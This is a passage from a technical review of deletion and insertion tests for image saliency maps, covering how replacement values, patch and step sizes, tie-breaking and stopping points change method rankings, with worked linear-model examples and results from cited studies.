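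Suppose an order deletes a feature that lowers the output by 0.6 just before one that lowers it by 0.9. Swapping them lowers the reading between the two deletions by 0.3 and leaves every other reading unchanged. Any order not sorted from largest drop to smallest contains such a pair, so a swap can always improve it. The sorted order also gives the lowest possible reading at every step, because no other set of k features lowers the output more than the k with the largest drops.

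In a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, so Integrated Gradients with b as its reference image gives each feature a score of exactly gᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the drop in output when bᵢ replaces xᵢ. Occlusion with b measures this drop directly. Shapley values computed with b also equal gᵢ, because a feature's effect doesn't depend on which others are present. All three methods are therefore optimal in a deletion test that uses the same b, but none is guaranteed to be optimal if the test uses a different replacement value.

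Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that already have the reference colour, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black reference, even the black parts of a killer whale score zero. That score is right if the test also paints deleted pixels black, since painting a black pixel black changes nothing. But if the test paints them white, deleting the whale's black skin may change the output a great deal, even though the map ranks it behind every pixel with a positive score.

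Wang and Wang (2024) prove in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations* that finding the best deletion order is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. A greedy search, which at each step deletes the feature that lowers the output most, finds the best order if the features' contributions add up. In deep networks they don't, so the linear rule is only a guide to which methods a replacement value is likely to favour.

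### A reversal with two features

Take two features with weights w = (3, 1) and values x = (0.2, 0.9), and let c = 0. The gradient ranks feature 1 first because its weight is larger. Gradient times input ranks feature 2 first because 1 × 0.9 is more than 3 × 0.2. The table gives the output after zero, one and two deletions, first with a replacement value of 0 and then with −2.

| Replacement value | Map that sets the order | Outputs | Sum |
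|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient (feature 1, then 2) | 1.5, 0.9, 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 | Gradient times input (feature 2, then 1) | 1.5, 0.6, 0 | 2.1 |
| −2 | Gradient (feature 1, then 2) | 1.5, −5.1, −8 | −11.6 |
| −2 | Gradient times input (feature 2, then 1) | 1.5, −1.4, −8 | −7.9 |

A lower deletion score is better, so gradient times input ranks first when the replacement value b is 0, and the gradient ranks first when b is −2. The model, the image and both maps are the same throughout. The ranking switches at b = −0.15, where deleting either feature causes the same drop.

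Testers use both values in practice. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applies the ImageNet normalization, which maps the dataset mean to 0 and black to −2.12 in the red channel, −2.04 in the green and −1.80 in the blue. The example therefore amounts to a switch from mean gray to black.

The model doesn't define either value as neutral. Suppose someone measures the two features from −2 instead of from 0, so that they become 2.2 and 2.9, and lowers c to −8 to compensate. The model's output for every image stays the same. But gradient times input now scores the features 6.6 and 2.9, so the ranking changes to put feature 1 first because the scale starts at a different point. Similarly, a deletion test measures how much the output depends on the difference between the image and b, so tests with different values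 of b measure different things.

If b lies far below every pixel value, the differences xᵢ − b are all positive and nearly equal, so the best order is close to a ranking by weight, which the plain gradient gives. If b lies far above every pixel value, the differences are all negative and nearly equal, so the best order is close to the reverse of the gradient's ranking.

### Two propositions and a sign error

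Picard and colleagues use a linear model to argue that any replacement value will favour some methods over others. One of their propositions is that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the lowest deletion area when zero replaces each deleted pixel. The other is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which are identical in a linear model, get the lowest area when the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel.

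In a linear model, replacing input i with b = 0 makes the output drop by gᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, which is gradient times input. Integrated Gradients and occlusion give the same ranking if they also use zero. RISE gives this ranking too, because its score is a constant plus half of wᵢxᵢ.

With noise, the deletion test favours the wrong order. Noise with a mean of one half raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, so it raises the expected output by wᵢ/2. Deleting the pixel with the largest weight first therefore raises the curve as early and as far as possible, which gives the worst deletion score. In the two-feature example, the gradient's order gives expected outputs of 1.5, 3.0 and 3.5, a sum of 8.0. The opposite order gives 1.5, 2.0 and 3.5, a sum of 7.0, which is the better score.

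Picard and colleagues apply the rearrangement inequality the wrong way round in their proofs for both zero and noise. In the proof for zero, they also give the largest multiplier to the feature deleted first, although a feature set to zero contributes nothing to any later reading, and the two errors cancel. In the proof for noise, the multipliers are ordered correctly, so the misapplied inequality reverses the conclusion.

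Their broader claim still holds, because switching the replacement value from 0 to −2 changed which method scored best on the same linear model. The gradient's order is optimal when the replacement darkens every pixel by the same amount, for example if the tester subtracts the noise instead of adding it. Adding noise with a mean of zero would favor no order, because the expected output would not change. If noise replaces the pixel, as in Picard and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary rule applies with bᵢ set to the average of the noise. For uniform noise between 0 and 1, the best order then follows wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which is neither the gradient nor gradient times input.

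Picard and colleagues extend both propositions to insertion. In a linear model with fixed replacement values, the model's outputs after k steps of deletion and k steps of insertion always add up to f(x) + f(b), so the order with the lowest deletion area also has the highest insertion area. The extension holds when the replacement value is zero, but has the same sign error when it is noise.

### Rankings on real networks

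Picard and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the faulty proof. They computed deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 saliency maps produced by 12 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The study used eleven replacement values in all. Deletion rankings of the methods changed so much with the replacement value that the researchers consider them unreliable, though insertion rankings were steadier on this network. For a vision transformer, tested with nine replacement values and 6,000 saliency maps, deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and insertion rankings depended more on the replacement value than they had for the ResNet-50.

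Some of the eleven values were devised for the study, and a few are odd, such as scrambling the phases or magnitudes of the waves that make up the image. Rankings would probably vary less among the few values testers normally use, but they would still vary, because those values include both black and mean gray.

Blücher and colleagues compared three well-known methods by deleting the most relevant patches first. When they replaced the deleted patches with patches from random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked first, LRP second and plain gradient saliency third. When they used a diffusion model to fill the gaps instead, LRP ranked first, gradient saliency second and Integrated Gradients third.

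The linear rule partly explains this. Blücher and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with its default reference of zero, which is the dataset mean after normalization. Patches from random training images also average out to roughly the dataset mean, so the map and the test used nearly the same reference on average. But under the linear rule, a method with the best most-relevant-first order should also do best when the least relevant features are removed first. Integrated Gradients came last of the three methods in that test, with the same training patches. Something besides the average colour must affect the ranking, perhaps the contradictory objects that those patches add to the image.

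Stassin and colleagues measured the disagreement. Using a ResNet-50, they scored nine attribution methods and three dummies on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the results across four replacement values. The dummies, which don't depend on the network, were a random map, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. The replacement values were black, white, random numbers between 0 and 1, and random numbers between the lowest and highest values in the image or patch.

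They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For pixel flipping, tau between the rankings from two replacement values sometimes fell below 0.2. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs of methods keep their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. A benchmark whose rankings depend this much on the replacement value provides very little evidence about which of two methods is better.

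Selectivity, a version of the same test that deletes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, stayed above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values, so more than 92% of the pairs of methods kept their order. This is a large improvement in consistency, but the ranking was not necessarily right, because with the ResNet-50 both pixel flipping and Selectivity ranked the random map highly. Stassin and colleagues recommend using several replacement values in any comparison. This would expose results that depend on the chosen value, but not a bias that all the values share.

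### Maps that use the test's own replacement

Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all need a replacement value or reference to compute their attributions. The linear rule predicts that a method has an advantage when this value matches the one the tester chose. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage for Shapley values. They divided each image into 25 patches, few enough for the sampled Shapley values to converge, and computed the values with four replacements: the dataset mean, patches from training images, a colour drawn from the image, and the classical inpainting algorithm from OpenCV. They then tested each set of maps with all four replacements.

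They scored the maps in two ways. The difference score subtracts the area for most-relevant-first removal from the area for least-relevant-first removal, so higher is better. The other score is how far the area for most-relevant-first removal falls below the area for random-order removal. Across the two scores and four test replacements, the matching Shapley values came first in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, Shapley values computed with training patches came first by 0.0015 and 0.0007, which is effectively a tie.

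The advantage of matching the test's replacement varied. When the test used the dataset mean, Shapley values computed with training patches did only 0.001 worse on the difference score than those computed with the mean. When the test used training patches, Shapley values computed with the mean did 0.065 worse than those computed with patches. The two replacements would be nearly interchangeable on average in a linear model, so the 0.065 gap must come from how the network reacts to real image content.

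The next table compares the Shapley values with other methods on a ResNet-50, using the difference score and OpenCV inpainting as the test's replacement.

| Method | Difference score |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, OpenCV inpainting (matched) | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, dataset mean (worst mismatch) | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, OpenCV inpainting | 0.33 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |

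Even the worst mismatched Shapley values outperform LRP and PredDiff, a form of occlusion that removes one patch at a time. Blücher and colleagues take this as reassurance that the replacement value doesn't dominate the result. But mismatching reduces the Shapley values' lead over LRP from 0.12 to 0.05, so more than half of their apparent superiority comes from using the same inpainting as the test.

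Their results also include an exception. When a diffusion model supplied the replacements and the test used only most-relevant-first removal, LRP beat the random order by 0.21, Shapley values computed with the dataset mean by 0.20, and those computed with training patches by 0.22. Gaps of 0.01 are too small to settle much, but mismatched Shapley values don't win in every test.

All the Shapley values also scored the same 25 patches that the tester later deleted, while LRP and the gradient methods scored single pixels, and Blücher and colleagues averaged those scores over each patch. The experiment isolates the effect of matching the replacement value, but the patches still match the test for every Shapley map.

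A developer can deliberately exploit a metric's dependence on the replacement value. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues note in *BEE* that researchers have not agreed on the right metric or replacement, and they adapt each explanation to the metric by searching over reference images. Wang and Wang's greedy search goes further by building its order directly from the network's outputs under deletion, and it beat every existing attribution method they tried. Either approach should score well on the metric it was fitted to, so checking whether its maps are faithful requires a different test.

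### MambaLIFT under a second replacement value

Few papers that introduce an attribution method check whether it still outperforms other methods when the replacement value changes, but *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) does. Its method explains VMamba, a family of image classifiers that read a picture as sequences scanned in four directions. Like Integrated Gradients, the method explains the difference between the logits for the image and a reference. Its main rival is MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network.

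The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images that were not used to develop the method. Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the mean colour in steps of 10%, tracked the logit, and computed the difference score. MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller network, VMamba-T, and they scored 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger VMamba-B. MambaLIFT's lead was statistically significant on both networks.

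They then kept the maps and replaced deleted pixels with a blurred copy instead, using a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The lead shrank on both networks:

| Network | 95% interval for the lead, mean colour | 95% interval for the lead, blur |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 0.223 to 0.347 | 0.003 to 0.118 |
| VMamba-B | 0.032 to 0.158 | −0.029 to 0.087 |

With a replacement value other than the mean colour, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B, by criteria fixed in advance. The ranking didn't reverse, but the claim that MambaLIFT is superior holds only for the mean colour.

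Tuning may explain part of this. Kakati and Puhan tuned both methods on a separate set of 1,000 images, keeping the settings that scored best with mean-colour replacement. They searched over a numerical setting for both methods, and also over three kinds of reference image for MambaLIFT. On those tuning images, MambaLIFT reached 4.10 with an average over four random-noise references but at most 3.83 with a mean-colour reference, slightly below MambaLRP's best of 3.85. MambaLIFT's lead therefore depended on its reference image as well as on the replacement used in the test.

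The matching reference wasn't the best one, contrary to what the linear rule predicts. Integrated Gradients shows this more clearly. On VMamba-T with mean-colour replacement, it scored 0.42 with the mean colour as its reference and 2.54 with the four noise references, while a random map scored 0.01. On VMamba-B, the scores were 0.49 and 2.68.

One reason could be that Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores. Pixels that count strongly against the class are then removed early, which raises the output, whereas the linear rule needs signed scores. But they treated the maps from noise references in the same way, so absolute values can't account for the whole gap. Averaging over four references may also help by reducing chance errors in the individual maps. Sturmfels and colleagues recommend it because a random reference pixel is sometimes close in value to the real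 one, which wrongly gives that pixel a score near zero.

Matching the replacement colour in Integrated Gradients to the one in the deletion test doesn't guarantee that the map describes the images the test will use. Integrated Gradients takes its gradients along a path of faded copies of the whole picture, while a deletion test uses pictures in which some pixels are intact and the rest are grey. Unlike a linear model, a deep network has different gradients on these two kinds of picture. Shapley values do use partly replaced pictures, which may be why matching helped more with them in Blücher and colleagues' experiment.

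### Why scattered maps react more than smooth ones

Wang and Wang ran deletion tests on plain gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, replacing deleted pixels with zeros, means or blurred values. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients got very different scores depending on the replacement value, while Grad-CAM's scores for zeros and blur were much closer together. This difference matches the shape of the maps, since the first two methods highlight isolated pixels and Grad-CAM highlights connected regions.

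The linear model suggests one cause. Changing a flat replacement colour changes the output after a deletion by the size of that change times the sum of the deleted pixels' weights. Suppose eight neighbouring pixels have weights that alternate between +1 and −1. A gradient map ranks the four +1 pixels highest, so after they are deleted, raising the replacement value by 0.5 raises the output by 2. With a smooth map, the first four pixels deleted are in a row, two of each sign, so their weights cancel and the same change has no effect on the output. Neighbouring gradients in real networks also often differ in sign, though they rarely cancel exactly. The argument does not cover maps that use absolute gradients, because those rank large weights of both signs highly.

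Edges are a second cause, which applies whether or not the scores are signed. Deleting 1,024 isolated pixels creates 4,096 borders between a replaced pixel and an intact one, while deleting the same number in a 32 by 32 square creates 128. With black or gray, each border may be a sharp jump that the network reacts to, as in Wang and Wang's 2022 experiment, where scattering the deletions made the score fall faster. With blur, the jumps nearly vanish because each isolated pixel takes a value close to its intact neighbours, so the network loses little information. Changing from gray to blur therefore removes most of the effect of scattered deletions, whereas a large connected region loses its fine detail under either replacement.

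The gap between pixel flipping and Selectivity in Stassin and colleagues' results is consistent with both causes. Selectivity deletes whole patches, which cancels opposing weights and reduces the number of borders whatever the map looks like. They also observe that gradient-based methods, which produce sparse, finely detailed maps, usually score better than other methods on faithfulness metrics. They suggest using these metrics to compare maps of a similar kind, gradient maps with each other and Grad-CAM with related methods.

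Wang and Wang warn of circular reasoning in research on the metrics themselves. Someone who studies replacement values using only gradient maps will probably conclude that the choice matters enormously, while someone who uses only Grad-CAM may conclude that it hardly matters. Whether the metric looks sound then depends on the methods it is supposed to evaluate.

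## Patch size, step size and where the curve stops

Besides a replacement value, a tester has to choose the patch (the pixels removed together), the step (the number of patches removed between two readings) and the stopping point. Papers often treat these three settings as one. For example, "a deletion test with 1% steps" could mean removing about 500 scattered pixels at a time from a 224 by 224 pixel image, or removing one 22 by 22 square at a time.

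Patch size determines which edited images lie between the intact image and the fully replaced one. Step size determines how many of those images the tester evaluates, and the stopping point determines how much of the curve counts. A larger step can't make up for a patch that is too small, because removing 500 scattered pixels at once produces the same image as removing them one by one.

### From pixel scores to patch scores

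Most attribution methods score individual pixels, so a tester who removes patches has to combine the pixel scores in each patch into one. Blücher and colleagues average them. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which introduced the attribution method IBA, sums them. Both rules give the same order when all patches are the same size, but when sizes differ, summing favours large patches, because many weak scores can add up to more than a few strong ones.

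Suppose one patch of four pixels has scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four scores of 0.3. A pixel-by-pixel test removes the 0.9 pixel first. A test that averages scores within each patch starts with the second patch, because its mean is 0.3 and the other's is 0.225. Averaging therefore favors maps whose high scores are close together, and a method that finds a few decisive pixels can lose its advantage.

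When a patch contains negative scores, averaging the scores gives a different result from averaging their absolute values. If the scores alternate between +1 and −1, the first average is 0 and the second is 1. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, describe their patch score as a mean, but their formula adds up absolute values, and Gevaert and colleagues use the same formula. For a method with signed scores, a programmer who follows the text can therefore rank the patches differently from one who follows the formula.

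Averaging can also help noisy methods. Blücher and colleagues found that plain gradient saliency (using absolute values) did better than Integrated Gradients, which has the stronger theoretical justification. They suspect that gradients averaged over a patch already give a clear signal. They saw the same advantage with 5,000 patches per image, each only about 3 pixels wide.

### Why scattered pixels lower the output

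Deleting scattered pixels fills an image with high-frequency artefacts, which are abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. A single gray pixel among intact neighbours is about as abrupt a change as an image can contain. Gevaert and colleagues warn that these artefacts can push an image away from the training data and make the network's output arbitrary.

The amount of artificial edge depends on the width of the patch. Suppose a tester removes a share p of the patches at random. Two neighbouring patches then differ, one gone and one intact, with a probability of 2p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the total length of the boundaries between patches gives, for an image W pixels wide and patches s pixels wide,

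edge length ≈ 4p(1 − p) × W²/s

With 10% of a 224-pixel image gone, single pixels create about 18,000 pixels of edge, and patches 32 pixels wide create fewer than 600.

These edges reach nearly every part of the network's first layer. In a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, the first filters cover windows of 7 by 7 pixels. If a random 10% of the pixels are replaced, the chance that all 49 pixels in a window are intact is 0.9⁴⁹, or 0.6%, so more than 99% of windows contain a replaced pixel. If the same 10% is replaced in squares of 32 by 32 pixels, about 14% of windows contain one.

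Wang and Wang (2024) tested the effect of patch size by deleting up to 15% of each ImageNet photograph in random order, without using a saliency map. They used patches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and replaced them with either zeros or blurred values. With zeros, the model's output fell faster when the patches were smaller. Since the same share of the image was missing at each patch size, they attribute the difference almost entirely to distribution shift. That seems right, because deleting scattered pixels removes less information than deleting squares. Each scattered pixel is nearly the same as its neighbours, which are still there.

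The output fell more slowly with blur than with zeros, and the gap between the two shrank as the patches grew. Wang and Wang take this as a sign that large patches solve both problems of replacement. Zeros should push the output too low because they shift the image, and blur should keep it too high because it leaves information behind. So if the two nearly agree, the correct value must lie between them.

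This argument holds only if blur causes no distribution shift, but Jain and colleagues found that blur reduces missingness bias without removing it. The test also stops at 15% of the image, which is about seven of the 49 patches when each is 32 pixels wide, and most of the object usually remains at that point. The two curves may agree partly because neither has fallen far.

### TRACE and the best possible order

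When a study compares settings by how they rank a few familiar methods, its results depend on which methods it includes. Wang and Wang avoid this with a search called TRACE, short for "trajectory importance". A deletion score depends only on the order of the patches, so the best possible map is the one that produces the best order. TRACE searches for that order without using any attribution method, and Wang and Wang compare the best achievable score under each setting.

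They usually divide the image into 49 patches, which allows about 6 × 10⁶² orders, far too many to try. TRACE therefore uses simulated annealing, a standard search method:

1. Start with some order of the patches and compute its score.
2. Swap two patches and compute the score again.
3. If the new order is better, keep it. If it is worse, keep it anyway with a small probability, which depends on how much worse it is and on a number called the temperature.
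4. Lower the temperature by 0.1% and return to step 2, for 5,000 rounds in all.

Accepting some bad swaps early on helps the search escape orders that no single swap can improve. The search requires a lot of computation, since recomputing a curve of 50 readings in every round takes 250,000 runs of the network for one image.

Simulated annealing doesn't guarantee the best order, so Wang and Wang checked how close it comes. With only 16 patches, there are 65,536 possible pictures, few enough to run them all. For each number of deleted patches, they found the set whose deletion lowered the output most. Each set need not contain the previous one, as it would in a real deletion order, so no order can score better than the curve these sets produce. TRACE's curve almost coincides with this limit. The same check is impossible with 49 patches, which allow about 560 trillion pictures, so the evidence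 that TRACE is nearly optimal comes from a much easier problem than the one it was then used on.

The best orders score far higher than those produced by existing methods. On a ResNet-18 with zeros as the replacement value, TRACE reached a difference score of 31.69 (here computed from sums of readings), while Grad-CAM, the best existing method, reached 16.24.

A better score does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. Wang and Wang took a photograph of a crane and searched for the deletion order that lowers the network's output fastest. With 16 patches, the result picked out meaningful parts of the picture, but it became noisier as the patches shrank. Smaller patches give the search more ways to lower the output without removing the bird. Wang and Wang ask whether the explanation that maximises a metric is the one people want.

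### Whether the replacement value still matters

Wang and Wang conclude that the replacement value can have a negligible effect when the tester deletes patches instead of pixels. They base this partly on TRACE's scores, which change little on most of the networks they tried, whether the replacement is zeros, the mean or blur. Their results for eight existing attribution methods on six networks are a more direct test of the claim.

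On three of the networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161), all eight methods keep exactly the same order under all three replacement values. On VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, the best method stays the same and only neighbours further down swap places. AlexNet, the oldest of the six, is the exception:

| Replacement value on AlexNet | IBA | RISE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8.13 | 7.43 | 21.83 |
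| Mean | 9.20 | 10.65 | 23.32 |
| Blur | 9.20 | 10.65 | 26.78 |

Among the eight existing methods, IBA ranks first and RISE fifth with zeros, but they swap places with the mean or blur. TRACE's score is 23% higher with blur than with zeros.

On AlexNet, the scores for the mean and for blur differ by at most 0.01 for seven of the eight existing methods, but by almost 3.5 for TRACE. The scores don't match this closely on any other network, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. If so, the reversal between IBA and RISE would still appear, but in one comparison instead of two.

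The results on five of the six networks are good support for using patches, and they agree with those of Stassin and colleagues, whose rankings were also much steadier with patches than with pixels. But "negligible" is too strong, especially since Wang and Wang compared only three simple replacement values.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a larger effect with patches. They tested saliency maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, removing the transformer's own patches each time. When they replaced the patches with an extreme black, far outside the normal range of the scans, random deletion had an area of 0.355 and the best method 0.346, so the test barely separated a good map from a random one. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention layers, which required no replacement, random deletion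 scored 0.512 and the best methods 0.336.

### Large patches for simple fills, small ones for inpainting

The best patch size depends on the replacement value. Blücher and colleagues deleted patches at random and varied the number of patches per image from 10 to 500. The output for the original class fell less with large patches when the replacements were simple (the dataset mean, a colour from the image, or patches from training images), and less with small patches when the replacements were inpainted by a classical algorithm or a diffusion model.

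The first trend is consistent with the artificial-edge explanation. The second depends on how hard each hole is to fill. When a tester removes a fifth of the image in small pieces, every hole has intact pixels close by, so the inpainting algorithm can fill it mostly from its surroundings. When the same fifth is removed in a few large pieces, the algorithm may have to generate a whole head or wheel. But inpainting is also likely to restore the deleted content in small holes, so the high output may partly mean that the deletion has failed.

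*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills deleted areas with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion and finds that filling patches works better than filling individual pixels, especially for convolutional networks. Scattered single-pixel holes are unlike anything Stable Diffusion normally has to fill. This finding is compatible with the second trend, despite the apparent contradiction, because the smallest patches in Blücher and colleagues' comparison were still about 10 pixels wide. Inpainting may work best with patches that are small but larger than a single pixel.

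Patch size also affects how methods rank. Using 40 combinations of settings, Blücher and colleagues checked how well each setting predicted whether a test would reproduce the most common ranking of methods. The number of patches had a correlation of 0.57 when the most relevant patches went first and 0.53 when the least relevant did, compared with 0.57 and 0.41 for the replacement value. The replacement value's correlations are biased upward, because replacement values have no natural order and the researchers used whichever order gave the highest correlation. The number of patches therefore predicted agreement with the most common ranking at least as well as the replacement value did, even though the replacement value changes the height of the curve much more.

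Even conclusions about the metric can depend on patch size. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes judging a map by comparing its score with that of the reversed map instead of a random one. This helped less when the test deleted single pixels than when it deleted patches (4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR and 32 by 32 on ImageNet).

### Patches that follow the picture

A square patch may contain half an ear and some sky. Rieger and Hansen instead divide each image into segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They argue that a feature such as an ear spans many pixels with nearly the same information, so removing one should change nothing. Their metric, IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), sorts the segments by their pooled saliency scores and replaces them one at a time with the dataset's mean colour. It then divides the model's output at each step by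 its output on the intact image and computes the area over the resulting curve, so a higher IROF score indicates a better saliency map.

They judged the metric by whether it distinguished a real map from a random one. On forty images, they used a paired t-test to compare the results of removing the top 10% according to a gradient saliency map with those of removing a random 10%. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

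| Test | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, mean colour | 5.44 | 0.0000036 |
| Segments, black | 1.58 | 0.12 |
| Squares, following Samek and colleagues | 2.77 | 0.0087 |
| Single pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| Single pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.062 |

With the mean colour as the replacement value, segments separated the map from chance far more clearly than squares or single pixels did, but with black they did worse than any other option. Rieger and Hansen state that every p-value is below 0.05, but the p-values for both tests with black are above it. Segments can therefore make the test much more sensitive, but only with a suitable replacement value. Their size may also contribute to their advantage over squares.

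Sensitivity doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. On a network that classifies skin diseases, an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the network, scored 30.3 on IROF, above Integrated Gradients at 29.2 and gradient saliency at 25.7. The result isn't absurd, because edges may happen to mark the outline of a skin lesion, which the network probably uses. But a tester who saw only the scores would prefer the edge detector to both saliency methods.

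Blücher and colleagues compared squares, SLIC segments and segments from the Segment Anything Model, a neural network that outlines objects and their parts. With about 75 patches per image, the object-shaped segments kept the output higher for all three simple replacements and narrowed the differences between replacement values. These segments made inpainting less reliable, because it is hard to fit a whole missing object into its surroundings. Part of the gain with simple replacements may come from the outline of the deleted segment, which can reveal what was there. Blücher and colleagues consider the object-shaped segments generally not worth the extra computation, because shape had little effect overall.

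Gevaert and colleagues see a use for both pixel-deletion tests and IROF. A method that finds the few pixels with the greatest effect on the network may do well on pixel deletion and badly on IROF, while a method that finds the right regions may do the opposite. Maps from the second kind of method are usually less noisy and easier to read.

### Sharp maps and coarse maps

The resolution of the map matters as well as the resolution of the test. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, introduced a method called HSIC. It lays a grid over the image, hides random cells, and measures how strongly the network's output depends on whether each cell is visible. They varied the grid for a network called MobileNetV2 and scored the resulting maps on 1,000 ImageNet images:

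| Cells per side of the map | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
| 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

A finer grid improved deletion scores but worsened insertion scores. Novello and colleagues explain that a map scores well on deletion when it pinpoints the most important region, since removing that region makes the output drop at once. Insertion starts from a black image, where one small region may not be enough to recognise anything, so a more spread-out map helps by also restoring useful surroundings early.

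Changing the grid affects insertion scores enough to change a method's rank. In the paper's main comparison of eleven methods on the same network, HSIC would rank second with a score of 0.402 and sixth with 0.340. This comparison is rough because the grid scores are averages over 27 runs with different sampling settings. Still, a developer could improve a method's deletion or insertion score by changing the grid, without improving the method itself.

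The same account may explain why RISE and HSIC each score better on one test. On a ResNet50, HSIC had the better deletion score (0.105 against RISE's 0.114), while RISE had the better insertion score (0.554 against HSIC's 0.481). RISE's maps are visibly more spread out than HSIC's.

A map may also score higher when the test removes patches of the same size as those used to make it. *Restricting the Flow* made occlusion maps with windows of 8 by 8 and 14 by 14 pixels, and tested each by removing tiles of both sizes. On one network, the difference score of the finer map was 0.162 with small tiles and 0.130 with large ones. The coarser map scored 0.228 and 0.231. Each map scored higher with tiles of its own window size, but the coarser map scored higher than the finer one with both tile sizes, so matching the sizes had less influence than the quality of the map.

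### Steps, readings and cost

Once the patches and their order are fixed, the step size affects only how accurately the readings trace the curve. If the output drops sharply just after one reading and then levels off, the trapezoid rule's straight line to the next reading lies above the real curve, so the computed area is too large.

For a curve that never rises, the error has a simple limit. Within each step, the true area lies between a rectangle as tall as the first reading and one as tall as the second. The trapezoid lies exactly halfway between the two. Adding up the steps gives

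error ≤ (step width / 2) × (first reading − last reading)

If the output falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the error is at most 0.0225 with 5% steps and 0.0045 with 1% steps. RISE beat LIME by 0.014 in the original deletion test by Petsiuk and colleagues, so 5% steps could in principle hide a lead of that size.

The actual error is usually smaller, and it varies between maps. Suppose the output is e^(−20t) after a share t of the image has been removed, so that it halves with every 3.5% removed. The true area is 0.050, but ten steps give 0.066, twenty give 0.054 and a hundred give 0.050. For a second map with a slower curve, e^(−10t), the true area is 0.100 and ten steps give 0.108. With ten steps, the better score is inflated more, so the gap between the two maps shrinks from 0.050 to about 0.043.

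More readings require more computation. Comparing eight methods on 1,000 images takes 808,000 runs of the network with 1% steps and 168,000 with 5% steps. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 ways of producing a map and read each curve at only ten points.

The curve usually bends most at the start, so a compromise is to use small steps there and larger ones later. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) removes 0.25% of the pixels in each of the first 100 steps and 1% in each of the remaining 75. This takes 176 runs instead of the 401 needed for steps of 0.25% throughout. With uneven steps, the area formula must weight each trapezoid by its width, because a plain average of the readings would give the first quarter of the pixels removed more than half of the weight.

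### Ties in enlarged maps

Many saliency maps are coarser than the image. Grad-CAM often produces a 7 by 7 grid of scores, which software then enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels. If the software copies each score, every cell becomes a block of 1,024 pixels with the same value. A tester who removes 1% of the pixels at a time removes about half a block per step, and the map doesn't determine which half goes first.

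The sorting routine then determines the order in which tied pixels are removed. A routine that keeps them in their stored order removes the block row by row, while one that shuffles them removes it as scattered dots, which creates the high-frequency artefacts described above. Two testers can therefore get different curves from the same map, patch size and step size.

Enlarging the map by interpolation blends neighbouring scores, which removes most of these ties. But the order within each block then comes from the blending rather than from anything the method measured at that scale. Grad-CAM also sets negative scores to zero, so large parts of the image can remain tied at the bottom of the ranking.

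Wang and Wang break ties by the pixels' index numbers, and Pihlgren and Främling use an arbitrary but fixed order. Both rules make the result repeatable, but it still depends on the order chosen. A tester could instead remove all tied pixels together, or choose patches that match the cells of the saliency map.

Pihlgren and Främling compared maps that give every pixel in a segment the same score with maps whose scores fade towards the segment's edges. The fading maps did better for every method and every way of segmenting the image. For RISE on a 7 by 7 grid, the difference score rose from 15.9% to 17.6%. Ties may have contributed to the gain. With ten readings, each step removes between five and six cells, so nearly every reading falls partway through a block of tied pixels. But only one block is incomplete at any reading, so most of the gain probably comes from the smoother map itself.

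### Where to stop

Samek and colleagues (2015) and Gevaert and colleagues perturbed only about 15% of the image in their experiments. Gevaert and colleagues argue that later readings mean less because images become less like the training data as more pixels are removed. Shanklin and colleagues formally define the area over the curve for any number of steps, from one up to the number of regions. Each choice of how many steps to use is in effect a different metric, and two of these metrics can rank the same maps differently.

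Suppose a tester removes 10% of an image at a time and gets the following model outputs for two saliency maps. The last two columns give the area under each map's curve up to that point, divided by the fraction of the image removed.

| Removed | Output, map 1 | Output, map 2 | Area, map 1 | Area, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
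| 30% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
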